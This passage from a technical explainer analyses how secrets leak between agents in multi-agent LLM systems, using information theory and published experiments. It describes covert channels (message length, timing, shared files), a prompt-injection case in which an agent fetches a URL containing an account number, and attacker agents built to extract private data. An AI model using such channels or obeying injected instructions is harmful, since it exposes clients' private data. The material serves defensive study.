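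Conversely, a graph can be acyclic and restrict very little. If five agents are in a line and each has an arrow to every later one, the graph has no loops, but the last agent reads the other four's answers, and a secret given to the first can affect everyone. Missing paths keep information from an agent, and acyclicity rules out only paths that lead from later agents back to earlier ones.

It therefore matters where a secret enters the graph. If the firm needs the client's name and address only for the letter, it can give them to Writer instead of putting them in the file. Redactor then has less to remove, and the name and address can't affect any other agent because none is downstream of Writer.

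### When every path goes through one agent

Noninterference doesn't hold between Intake and Researcher, because the firm wants Researcher to learn something about the case. Instead, the firm needs everything Researcher learns from the file to come through Redactor.

Rushby studied the same arrangement in a device that encrypts network traffic. Messages arrive on the "Red" side in plain text. Their contents go through an encryption unit to the "Black" side, which sends them out. The addresses go through a separate bypass, because the network has to read them. Red may send information to Black only through the encryption unit or the bypass.

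Goguen and Meseguer had hoped to describe such rules as lists of noninterference statements, but their original definition can't express them. Stating that Red doesn't interfere with Black forbids any effect, including the encrypted messages that the device exists to send, but omitting the statement permits everything. Rushby adopted Haigh and Young's solution, which checks what Black can see by deleting only those of Red's actions that no permitted intermediary has had a chance to pass on.

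Suppose that, at the firm, Intake writes a summary, Redactor cleans it, Intake then corrects the summary, and Researcher starts work. The original summary is allowed to affect Researcher because Redactor acted after Intake wrote it, but the correction is not, because Redactor never handled it. If the correction changes Researcher's context, information is getting around Redactor.

The firm's graph passes this test if the conditions of the proof hold. If a program that always returns the same text replaces Redactor, nothing that depends on the file can reach Researcher, so the earlier proof applies. Researcher therefore can't tell two files apart if Redactor would write the same text for both. *PerMIT* (2026), a system for agents' long-term memory, has a machine-checked guarantee of a similar kind. It compares runs that have used the same random numbers but may have completely different untrusted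 memories. If the protected agent acts differently in two such runs, the recorded transcripts of what the system displayed must also differ, so untrusted memories can't influence the agent without changing the transcript.

Rushby adds that specifying what the encryption unit and the bypass must do is a separate problem, and the same goes for Redactor.

### Testing by swapping the secret

Based on this definition, one could test isolation by running the team twice, changing only the client file, and comparing what the supposedly isolated agents receive in each run.

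The test can be exact for Rates. The firm saves one set of prices, empties all memories, fixes the task text, and records Rates's full context in both runs. Rates has no parents, so its context contains no model output. The two recordings should therefore match character for character, and any difference means something is wrong.

It is better to compare contexts than answers, because a model can read something without repeating it. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted random strings and absurd claims in a private passage and checked whether a model in a later role repeated them. It never did, even when the passage was visible to it. A version of the swap worked better. The researchers measured how likely the model was to write a fixed piece of the later role's text after the real passage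 and after an altered one. Measured influence was 54.4% when the passage was visible and 13.6% when it was hidden.

The exact test fails when outsiders read each other's answers. Models phrase things differently each time, so the contexts would differ even if the firm used the same file twice. One fix is to replace every model with a simple program that returns everything it was given, which removes the randomness and prevents secrets from being lost in a paraphrase. If any of the file's text then turns up in an outsider's context, the orchestrating code has sent it there. This version of the test would expose a framework that broadcasts every message by default, but it wouldn't show what real models do with their tools.

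To test the real models, the firm has to run the team many times with each file and compare how often different things happen. With a system that behaves randomly, as *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) points out, only statements about probability distributions are possible. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, write the requirement in a form that simplifies to

$$\sup_{c}\;\sup_{s_0,\,s_1}\; d\bigl(\mu_{c,s_0},\,\mu_{c,s_1}\bigr) \le \delta .$$

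Here $\mu_{c,s}$ is the probability distribution of what an observer sees in situation $c$ with secret $s$, and $d$ is the distance between two distributions. "Sup" means that the bound $\delta$ must hold for the worst situation and pair of secrets. For the firm's outsiders, the proof gives $\delta = 0$. Li and colleagues use the formula as a standard and don't claim that their defence satisfies it.

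Small differences take many runs to detect. If a phrase appears in 10% of runs with one file and 12% with the other, the firm needs about 3,800 runs with each file to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a leak happens once in a thousand runs, there is about a 74% chance that it won't appear in 300 runs. The firm should also randomize the order in which it runs the two files, because otherwise a model update halfway through could look like a leak.

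Samples can differ by chance, so, as Li and colleagues say, a finite sample doesn't conclusively show a violation either. The evidence is much stronger when the secret itself appears in the agent's output. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an agent summarises an email containing a planted instruction. In two runs with different account numbers, the agent tries to fetch a web address containing that run's account number, which is very unlikely to happen twice by chance.

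Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because the formula covers every situation and every pair of secrets, while the firm has tried only one task and two files. Suppose the software runs Rates only for clients with investments, and both test files mention investments. Rates runs both times and reads the same prices, so the test doesn't detect that whether Rates runs depends on the client's file.

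## How much can leak along the connections that are allowed?

Researcher can learn from the client file only through Redactor's message, so the size of that message limits how much Researcher can learn. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, lets us calculate that limit.

### Counting what a message reveals

Suppose the firm has 1,024 clients, with 32 in each of 32 industries, and each client is equally likely to be the one in the file. Someone with the client list could find the right client with ten yes-or-no questions, because each question can halve the list. The client's identity therefore carries 10 bits of information. If Redactor's message reveals only the industry, 32 candidates remain and finding the client takes five more questions, so the message has revealed 5 bits.

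This is the mutual information between the secret $S$ and the message $M$:

$$I(S;M) = H(S) - H(S\mid M).$$

$H(S)$, the entropy of the secret, is the uncertainty about it in bits. $H(S\mid M)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after someone reads the message. Here $H(S)$ is 10 bits and $H(S\mid M)$ is 5 bits.

If Researcher produces its output $E$ from $M$ alone, then $I(S;E)$ can't be larger than $I(S;M)$, by the data-processing inequality. Researcher can rephrase the message or reason about it for hours, but it can't tell the 32 clients apart, because the message contains nothing that distinguishes them. A more capable model may get closer to the limit of $I(S;M)$, but it can't exceed it.

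The proof adds up what $M$ and $E$ reveal together in two ways. The total is what $M$ reveals plus what $E$ adds for someone who has already read $M$, which is nothing because Researcher made $E$ from $M$. The total is also what $E$ reveals plus what $M$ adds for someone who has already read $E$, which can't be negative. So $E$ reveals at most as much as $M$.

Researcher can also search the web, which can make a vague message revealing. Suppose Redactor writes that the client's employer announced a merger on Tuesday. The message reveals little by itself, but Researcher can look up the merger and name the employer. The leak should therefore be measured by $I(S;M\mid Z)$, the information that $M$ gives about $S$ to someone who already has the public information $Z$.

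### A private agent and a public researcher

Eisenach and colleagues calculate a limit on leakage for their source-code example. In it, a private agent reads the code offline and communicates only by mail with a researcher that searches published papers.

Let $S$ be the private source code, $M$ everything the private agent sends to the researcher, $E$ everything the researcher sends out, and $Z$ the public inputs. If $E$ depends on $S$ only through $M$, and the private agent pads $M$ to a fixed size of $k$ bytes, then

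$$I(S;E\mid Z) \le I(S;M\mid Z) \le H(M\mid Z) \le 8k \text{ bits}.$$

The first step is the data-processing inequality. The second holds because the information a message carries about anything else is at most the message's entropy. The third holds because $k$ bytes contain $8k$ binary digits, so there are $2^{8k}$ possible messages, and the entropy of a message is at most the base-2 logarithm of that number.

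With 200 bytes, the limit is 1,600 bits. The example question, "Find recent advances in adaptive gradient methods", has 49 characters, so the private agent would add 151 bytes of filler. The limit stays at 1,600 bits even if the researcher downloads a thousand papers or falls under an attacker's control. A single agent with access to both the code and the network could leak information in every byte it sends.

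The size limit protects large secrets better than small ones. If the source code takes up 10 megabytes, 200 bytes is only 1/50,000 of it, so an attacker can't get the code out this way. But a 256-bit encryption key takes up 32 bytes, so six of them fit in the message, and the identity of one of the firm's 1,024 clients takes only 10 bits. The limit doesn't protect short secrets like these, so the firm has to rely on what Redactor writes.

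The limit also grows with each letter, because $M$ is the whole correspondence. Ten letters of 200 bytes can carry 16,000 bits. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) analyses conversations in which longer contact led to more disclosure. Agents had disclosed an average of 0.02 protected values after one turn and 0.32 after 20, and most of this disclosure happened by the third turn.

### Length, timing and shared files

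The calculation assumes that the message always has the same size. Suppose the private agent can instead send any number of bytes up to 200, and the software counts only the bytes it sends. There are 201 possible lengths, including zero, so the choice of length can carry up to $\log_2 201$, or about 7.7 bits, that the software doesn't count. For example, an empty message would count as zero bytes, but the researcher would still learn that it was empty.

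Length can also inform people who can't read the message, because encryption usually hides the content of a message but not its size. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, recorded encrypted traffic from 28 language models as they answered questions. They trained classifiers to recognise, from the sizes and timing of the data packets, when the question was about the legality of money laundering. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations they find with how few false alarms they raise. Random padding, sending words in batches and adding fake packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it. (Random padding only blurs the length of a message. The calculation above needs a fixed length, which hides it.)

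The private agent can also leak information through when it sends its letter. If it can choose any second within an hour, the choice can carry up to $\log_2 3{,}600$, or about 11.8 bits. If the private agent can write a one-megabyte file that the researcher can read, the file can carry 8 million bits, 5,000 times the limit for the letter. As Eisenach and colleagues say, the developer must either count every such route as part of $M$ or rule it out.

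L3M's permissions prevent the researcher from accessing the code and the private agent from accessing the network. They don't guarantee that mail is the only route between the two agents, and L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on how much information the mail carries.

Eisenach and colleagues have designed such a budget but not built it. For each kind of private data, the software would keep two running totals for an agent: how many bytes of that data it has read, and how many bytes it has sent out since it first read any. The agent can't have leaked more than the smaller total. If it has read 64 private bytes and then sends two requests of 50 bytes each, it has leaked at most 64 bytes, even though it sent 100. The software would count every outgoing byte in full, because a model can hide part of a secret in any of them.

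### Choosing from a short list

The same design includes a way to make the messages much smaller. The researcher offers a list of $N$ options, and the private agent replies with the number of the one it chooses. The reply carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, or 8 bits for 256 options, however much private material the agent has read. This works only if the options contain nothing private.

An exchange of offers and replies makes a loop, but the firm could get the same effect in a DAG. A new agent that reads only a public description of the task could write 256 research questions and send the list to both Redactor and Researcher. Redactor would then send Researcher the number of a question on the list. However, the list might not contain a question that fits the case well.

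Short lists also limit what gets into an agent. In L3M's bug-report example, ordinary code lets only "yes", "no" or "unclear" through to the agent that acts. One of three words carries at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, so a malicious report has at most that much influence on that agent. Over 100 calls, the limit is about 158 bits. These limits hold only if a call's timing and failures reveal nothing beyond the word. The code turns failures and timeouts into "unclear", which hides failures but not how long a call took. The limit also doesn't ensure that the answer is right, and a wrong "no" can still hide a real bug.

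*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) builds this idea into a system that tracks data. It ranks types of answer by how much information they can carry, with true-or-false values lowest, then fixed lists, then free text. A developer can let an agent act on a true-or-false answer from an untrusted source because the source then has only one bit of influence. Garby and colleagues object that, in a given run, nobody can tell whether such a value is the harmless answer the developer intended or a leak.

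Repetition weakens these limits, as it did in CaMeL's retry loop. Here is how quickly different kinds of message could identify one of the firm's 1,024 clients:

| What Redactor may send | Limit per message | Fewest messages that could identify the client |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bytes of text | 1,600 bits | 1 |
| a number from 1 to 256 | 8 bits | 2 |
| one of three words | 1.58 bits | 7 |
| yes or no | 1 bit | 10 |

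To protect a short secret this way, the firm has to limit the number of messages as well as their size.

These limits come from counting the possible messages, so they are more dependable than a low average leakage. Suppose Redactor handles a 128-bit key, and sends a blank in 99 runs out of 100 and the whole key in the other. The mutual information between the key and the message is only 1.28 bits, less than a choice among three words can carry, but anyone who reads the message has a 1% chance of getting the key.

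*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) studies maximal leakage, a measure that captures this. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which a message can improve someone's chance of guessing something about the secret. Requiring maximal leakage to be small is stricter than requiring mutual information to be small. This faulty Redactor has a maximal leakage of about 121 bits. Limiting the message to one of three words keeps both measures small, because the message can then at most triple the chance of a correct guess.

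### Does a longer chain leak more?

The data-processing inequality means that information about the client file cannot increase as it passes from Redactor to Researcher and down the chain. But later agents may have secrets of their own, which can also leak.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study a chain of $N$ agents. Agent $i$ reads the previous agent's output $O_{i-1}$, some public input $D_i$ and its own secret $S_i$, and produces

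$$O_i = A_i(O_{i-1}, D_i, S_i).$$

An attacker sees the final output and tries to infer all the secrets. Asif and Amiri assume that the secrets are independent of each other, that earlier secrets reach later agents only through the outputs, and that each agent's output reveals at most $\varepsilon_i$ about that agent's own secret. They prove that the final output reveals no more about all the secrets together than

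$$\varepsilon_N + 2\varepsilon_{N-1} + 4\varepsilon_{N-2} + \dots + 2^{N-1}\varepsilon_1.$$

If each of $N$ agents reveals at most $\varepsilon$ bits, the bound is $(2^N - 1)\varepsilon$, or 3.1 bits for five agents with a limit of 0.1 bits each. Asif and Amiri conclude that leaks amplify along the chain and that the earliest agents matter most.

The doubling comes from the proof, however. At each step, the proof allows an agent's output to reveal its own allowance plus everything the earlier agents revealed, so it counts the same leaks again and again. Starting from the last agent avoids this:

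$$I(O_N; S_1,\dots,S_N) = I(O_N;S_N) + I(O_N; S_1,\dots,S_{N-1}\mid S_N) \le \varepsilon_N + I(O_{N-1}; S_1,\dots,S_{N-1}).$$

The first term is at most the last agent's allowance. The second term is what the final output reveals about the earlier secrets. By the data-processing inequality, this can't exceed what the previous output revealed about them. Repeating the step back to the start of the chain gives a total of at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_N$, under the same assumptions, so an early agent's allowance counts no more than a late one's. For example, five agents that each reveal at most 0.1 bits can reveal at most 0.5 bits in total.

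Asif and Amiri also ran experiments with chains of two to five agents, using four small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The first agent interpreted the question and the second reasoned about it. Longer chains added an agent that refined the result, then one that rewrote it for privacy, then one that checked compliance. For the medical and financial questions, the secrets were things like private prompts and internal routing information. Asif and Amiri compared ordinary training with training that penalised each agent when its output revealed its secret. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on medical questions, with ordinary training first and penalised training second:

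| Agents | Average estimated mutual information per agent | Attacker fails to infer the secret | Harmless questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 / 0.06 | 42% / 81% | 95% / 89% |
| 3 | 0.70 / 0.08 | 33% / 78% | 93% / 87% |
| 4 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 26% / 74% | 90% / 84% |
| 5 | 1.05 / 0.14 | 21% / 70% | 87% / 81% |

The penalty cut the estimated leakage by almost 90% and reduced accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Results were similar for financial questions. With ordinary training, the attacker did better as the chain grew, even when the added agents were a privacy rewriter and a compliance checker.

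The figure that rises from 0.49 to 1.05 in the table is the average of the agents' own leakages. Asif and Amiri take the rise as support for their theorem, but the theorem limits how much the final output reveals about all the secrets together, given each agent's own leakage. The rise suggests that individual agents leaked more in longer chains, which neither bound predicts.

The estimates come from a neural network that can miss connections between outputs and secrets, so a low estimate doesn't prove that little leaked. The attacker's higher failure rate is better evidence that the penalty worked. The method requires training the agents, so a firm that rents a model over the internet may be unable to use it.

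### When harmless answers add up

In a chain, each agent has at most one parent. An agent with several parents can combine their answers and learn something that none of them revealed.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested how well agents prevent an attacker from combining their answers to infer private information. In one example, the first agent knows which customer number belongs to which name, the second knows what each customer bought, and the third has insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and is probably worried about his heart.

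Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios with both harmful and harmless combinations of this kind. The attacker, an agent running the Qwen3-32B model, asked one question at a time. They gave it a correct plan for what to ask and whom to ask, so that its success would depend on the defenders' answers and not on its skill at planning. They compared six defences:

- **Basic reasoning:** the agent thinks step by step about the question and its own data.
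- **Sensitive list:** it also knows which combinations of data are sensitive.
- **List and history:** it also sees the earlier questions.
- **Theory of mind:** it also estimates what the questioner already knows and is trying to find out.
- **Self-voting:** it votes several times on whether to answer and refuses if any vote is against.
- **Group vote:** the defenders pool their records of questions and answers, and any one of them can block a reply.

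In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed, and the second is the percentage of harmless scenarios that succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reasoning | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 71 / 64 |
| Sensitive list | 36 / 76 | 34 / 67 | 76 / 64 |
| List and history | 30 / 64 | 39 / 74 | 92 / 64 |
| Theory of mind | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
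| Self-voting | 97 / 57 | 93 / 61 | 81 / 66 |
| Group vote | 87 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

With Qwen and Gemini, the three simplest defences let the attacker succeed most of the time. Theory of mind stopped most attacks but also blocked many harmless requests. The group vote stopped nearly as many attacks without blocking more harmless requests than basic reasoning did. GPT-5 did about as well with just the list and the history, so a stronger model may not need the voting. All three models and the attacker are old by now. Even the best arrangement, the group vote with Gemini, allowed the harmless request and fully blocked the matching sensitive one in only 62% of pairs.

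An agent with several parents is much like this attacker, except that it gets the answers without asking. Suppose the firm's clients are spread over 32 towns, with one client for each combination of town and industry. Two redactors work from Intake's summary and send their versions to the same agent, one mentioning the industry and the other the town. Each message reveals 5 bits and leaves 32 candidates, but together they reveal all 10 bits and identify the client.

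Two messages can reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone. Suppose one parent sends a random eight-digit number, and another adds the client's eight-digit account number to it and sends the last eight digits of the sum. Neither message reveals anything alone, but an agent that reads both can subtract the first from the second to get the account number. So limiting what each message reveals about a secret doesn't limit what the messages reveal together. Size limits do add up, so two 200-byte messages can carry at most 3,200 bits between them, whatever the parents write.

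The two most elaborate defences are hard to use in a DAG. One requires an agent to guess its questioner's intentions, but parents never hear from their children. The other, the group vote, requires the defenders to exchange records, which would connect the parents in a loop. The firm could instead put a gatekeeper between the parents and the child to read all the answers and decide which to pass on. The gatekeeper could make the forbidden inference itself, so it should have no tools and no other children.

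*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveys ways of protecting private data from agents. Of these, it finds that only information-flow control, which labels data and tracks where it goes, covers both leaks by combination and leaks that build up across sessions.

A fixed graph has one advantage over the open-ended questioning in these experiments, because the developer knows before the run which outputs will end up in the same context. For each agent with several parents, the developer can check what those outputs would reveal together. If the danger comes from a shared customer number, as in John's case, each parent could use its own set of numbers so that the child can't match the records, though this would also prevent harmless matching.

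## What have experiments found about graph shape and leakage?

The calculations above give the most that could leak, but how much does leak depends on what agents write to each other. Researchers have measured this by giving one agent private data and looking for it elsewhere in the team. In most of these teams, agents could talk back and forth, so the results don't apply directly to a DAG.

### A curious agent in six kinds of network

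Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, gave one agent, the target, a private document, such as an adoption certificate with a child's name and birth date. The whole team then worked on a harmless question, such as why adoption certificates carry a unique identifier. The target had instructions to be cautious with sensitive information. Another agent, the attacker, had instructions to be curious and helpful and to collect every type of information the task mentioned. (In pilot runs, models often refused when the instructions openly told them to steal data.)

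In each round, every agent read its neighbours' latest answers and revised its own, for up to ten rounds. Liu and colleagues then checked what share of the personal details appeared in the attacker's last answer, or could be worked out from it by a judge model. They tried a chain, a circle, a tree, a star with one agent as the hub, a star whose outer agents also form a ring, and a complete network, where every agent is linked to every other. These are the percentages for teams of six:

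| Shape | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Star with ring | 23.6 | 15.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Star | 23.2 | 16.4 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Circle | 17.0 | 12.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Tree | 15.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Chain | 13.0 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

With Llama and DeepSeek, the complete network leaked most and the chain least. The two GPT models leaked so little that the order of the shapes means much less, and with GPT-4o-mini the tree came out worst. The choice of model mattered more than the shape: Llama's chain leaked almost three times as much as GPT-4o's complete network. (All four models are old by now.)

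Distance explains much of the difference between shapes. Averaging the published rates for the six-agent chain over all pairs at the same distance gives these percentages:

| Links between target and attacker | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 13.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 9.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
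| 5 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With Llama, an attacker next to the target recovered 25.0% of the details in the chain and 25.3% in the complete network, where all agents are neighbours, so the chain gave no protection against a neighbour. The chain's average was lower only because most pairs of agents in a chain aren't neighbours. The same holds for both GPT models. With DeepSeek, an attacker next to the target recovered less in the chain than in the complete network, but the figures are noisy. All positions in a complete network are equivalent, yet DeepSeek's rates for three placements ranged from 14.7% to 22.8%.

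Times and places leaked most easily, names rarely leaked, and social security and credit card numbers almost never did. This is a problem for the firm because a date alone can identify a client's employer, as with the merger announced on Tuesday.

The test also misses anything that the attacker read but didn't repeat, so the rates understate how much personal data entered its context.

### Ordinary work with no attacker

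Agents can also spread secrets when nobody is trying to get them. Ogundoyin and Ikram, in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, took 485 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business, and ran each with a coordinator and one worker. They then ran the same scenarios with larger teams. The added agents had no permission to read the protected data, so anything that reached them counted as a leak. These are the results with no attacker, using the model Qwen3-32B in LangGraph:

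| Team | Scenarios in which a secret reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 0% |
| Coordinator and six workers | 35.3% |
| Four peers | 45.6% |
| Seven peers | 44.1% |
| Ten peers | 44.7% |
| Hierarchy of seven, with three levels of agents | 49.9% |

The 0% is true by definition because the two-agent team has no added agents. With an attacker inside the team, the hierarchy's figure rose only to 52.2%.

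The share of scenarios with at least one unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% across all teams and attack levels. So the larger teams weren't much more likely to leak something, but their leaks reached agents that the smaller team didn't have. Going from four peers to ten made no clear difference.

Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated the test with other models. Across the larger teams, secrets reached added agents in 57 to 66% of scenarios with GPT-5-mini, 21 to 24% with Llama 3.3 70B and 9 to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The teams' ranking by leakage also changed from model to model, so the Qwen results don't show which shape is safest for another model.

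In longer scripted conversations, agents disclosed the protected value in 25.9% of the turns that asked them to confirm something, and in at most 2.7% of the turns of any other kind. This matters for a DAG because an agent in one can't go back to its parent to confirm a guess.

They also looked for secrets that two agents could piece together even though neither had them alone. They found no confirmed case among 172,949 pairs of agents. Patil and colleagues found many such leaks in scenarios built to contain them, so the new result suggests that these leaks are rarer in scenarios that weren't.

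### The same graph in different software

Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the seven-agent hierarchy in LangGraph and AutoGen with the same model. A secret reached an added agent in 49.9% of scenarios in LangGraph and 24.7% in AutoGen. To find out why, they split the runs by whether the agent that first accessed the secret had a direct link to an added agent or the secret had to pass through another agent first.

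| Route to the nearest added agent | AutoGen | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link | 34.0% | 55.9% |
| Through at least one other agent | 2.8% | 60.3% |

In AutoGen, an extra step stopped almost all the leaks. In LangGraph, it made no clear difference. The likely reason is that agents in the AutoGen runs passed messages along, so a secret got further only if each agent on the way repeated it. LangGraph kept a shared state that later agents could read, so they didn't depend on anyone's retelling. (Other differences, such as how the two frameworks schedule agents, may have contributed.)

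This is the difference between an execution graph and a read graph. A long path protects a secret only if the agents along it read each other's answers and not the original material. *LCGuard* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that share a model's stored internal state instead of text. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 88.0% of the time when the agents worked in sequence and 89.1% when they formed a hierarchy.

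Ogundoyin and Ikram also ran all 485 scenarios in eight frameworks, letting each coordinate its agents in its native way, such as handoffs or group chat. The model, prompts and tools were the same throughout. This time they counted unauthorised disclosures in every channel, including tool calls and saved files:

| Framework | Leakage rate |
|---|---|
| AutoGen | 43.38% |
| LangChain | 25.50% |
| LangGraph | 23.71% |
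| CrewAI | 21.01% |
| Semantic Kernel | 0.67% |
| LlamaIndex | 0.50% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.48% |
| Google ADK | 0.29% |

The highest leakage rate is about 150 times the lowest. The four lowest rates are too close to rank, but even the rates for CrewAI and Semantic Kernel differ about 31-fold. That gap persisted when the researchers changed how randomly the model chose its words. Tool inputs and outputs had the highest leakage rates of any channel. Several features of the software differed at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of them a developer should copy.

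AutoGen is the worst in this table, although it kept secrets from added agents better than LangGraph did. A framework can therefore leak a lot overall and still pass little down a chain.

### Filters that take the recipient into account

Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that finds possible secrets in a message, then checks whether the recipient may have them. If not, it encrypts the value, replaces it with a pseudonym, rewrites the passage or deletes it. A simpler filter removes sensitive data from every message, including messages to agents that need it.

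Without a filter, unauthorised readers could see 96.7% of the protected values that should have stayed hidden. The new filter cut this to 29.25%. Deleting every detected secret cut it to 28.3%, but let through only 20.5% of the authorised disclosures, compared with 94.1% for the new filter.

That advantage comes mainly from the 10 of 405 test scenarios that contained anything an agent was allowed to pass on. On the other 395, the two filters performed almost identically. In 95.5% of the remaining leaks, the filter had failed to detect the secret. It did worst on information without a recognisable format, such as a confidential strategy described in ordinary prose, letting through 55.7% of those disclosures.

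The researchers also tried withholding a value whenever the recipient had any path to an unauthorised agent. This blocked 14 of the 17 authorised disclosures in their development set. At the firm, the same rule would stop Intake from sending the client's name to Redactor, whose job is to remove it, because a path leads from Redactor to Researcher.

*Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) handles this with two modes. The strict mode withholds an item if any agent further down the planned workflow shouldn't have it. The other mode passes the item along and removes it only before it would reach an agent that shouldn't have it. For example, Redactor could have the name, and a gate on the arrow to Researcher would remove it.

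They tested both modes on 144 cases with four agents, one or two of them compromised, in directed chains, trees and branching graphs. These graphs are closer to a DAG than the peer networks above. Compared with a filter that considered only the next recipient and what it had already received, the two modes reduced the average number of unauthorised disclosures by 85.8% to 94.1% and kept at least 93.6% of the filter's task accuracy. The method assumes that the graph stays fixed during the run and that agents don't hide secrets in coded messages.

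### What an audit of the final answer misses

A firm might check for leaks by reading only the letter that Writer produces. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested how much such a check misses. The study ran 1,000 scenarios with each of five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

Messages between the agents leaked at least one sensitive detail in 68.8% of two-agent runs, shared memory did in 46.7% and the final output did in 27.2%. Single agents leaked in 43.2% of their final outputs, so splitting the work reduced leaks in the final output but created leaks between the agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the two-agent version also had more structured prompts, which may explain part of the improvement.

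In 2,076 runs (41.7%), the agents leaked something internally but the final output was clean. The paper says an audit of the final output would miss 41.7% of violations, but that is the share of all runs, including those with no leak. Such an audit would miss about 60% of the runs with a leak somewhere.

| Model | Leak in final output | Leak between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
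| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |

A leak here means that an agent passed on something the task didn't require. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, of which experts judged only 3 necessary. A scheduling agent that forwards a patient's diagnosis counts as leaking even if nobody outside the clinic sees it. The 68.8% therefore measures oversharing rather than how often outsiders obtained data. Agents leaked at a similar rate, 69.3%, in scenarios without an attack.

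Filters on the final output don't stop internal leaks. In a separate set of scenarios, one such filter cut leaks in the final output from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%. Filtering the internal messages and memory instead cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

For the firm, this means checking what agents send along each arrow, as well as Writer's letter. Researcher's search queries also need checking, because they leave the firm before Writer writes anything. In a smaller sample from the same benchmark, agents sent unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model.

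### One pass, with different things hidden

*1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI) describes the experiment closest to the firm's redaction step. The experiment used transcripts of meetings in which people discuss a secret about a colleague, who then joins them. The agents had to write a summary of the meeting for everyone that included the public information but left out the secret.

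The agents worked in a single pass, with no replies. An Extractor listed what happened in the meeting, a Checker sorted the items into private and public, and an Executor wrote the summary. In the two-agent version, the Extractor also did the sorting. Li and colleagues varied whether the Executor received all the items, with the private ones labelled, or only the public ones. They also varied whether it could read the original transcript.

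In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of summaries that leaked the secret, the second is the percentage that left out public information, and the third is the percentage that did either.

| Arrangement | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.5 / 23.5 / 48.5 | 23.0 / 12.0 / 26.3 |
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 3.0 / 27.5 / 29.5 | 2.0 / 32.5 / 34.0 |
| Two agents, labels, transcript | 15.0 / 23.0 / 34.5 | 7.0 / 15.0 / 21.5 |
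| Two agents, public only, transcript | 6.0 / 20.0 / 24.5 | 11.0 / 11.5 / 22.0 |
| Two agents, labels, no transcript | 20.5 / 28.0 / 41.0 | 6.0 / 20.5 / 26.0 |
| Two agents, public only, no transcript | 0.5 / 47.0 / 47.5 | 12.0 / 13.0 / 24.5 |
| Three agents, labels, transcript | 24.0 / 23.5 / 42.0 | 5.0 / 20.0 / 24.5 |
| Three agents, public only, transcript | 3.0 / 19.5 / 20.5 | 15.0 / 9.0 / 23.5 |
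| Three agents, labels, no transcript | 13.0 / 23.5 / 31.5 | 8.5 / 10.0 / 17.5 |
| Three agents, public only, no transcript | 9.0 / 26.0 / 32.0 | 15.0 / 8.5 / 23.0 |

Only the arrangements with "public only" and "no transcript" resemble the path from Intake through Redactor to Researcher. If the Executor can read the transcript, it can still see the secret there even when an agent removes the secret from its own message.

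With two Llama agents, this arrangement almost eliminated leaks, but nearly half the summaries left out public information. With GPT-4o, secrets leaked in 12% of cases with two agents and 15% with three. Letting the Executor read the transcript made almost no difference. The Executor had no other source for the secret, so an earlier agent almost certainly caused these leaks by mistaking the secret for public information.

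GPT-4o leaked less when the Executor received the secrets with labels. The labels may help the Executor catch secrets that would otherwise look safe to repeat because they arrive among approved items. Llama usually leaked more with labels, so it benefited from having less to handle. These results are for summaries written by well-meaning agents, and an Executor under an attacker's control could ignore the labels.

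The best arrangement for each model had three agents, but the ranking is uncertain because the margins of error on the third number are about 6 to 9 points for most arrangements. Asking one agent to reason through the same steps also prevented almost all leaks, but led to more omissions.

### What carries over to a one-way graph

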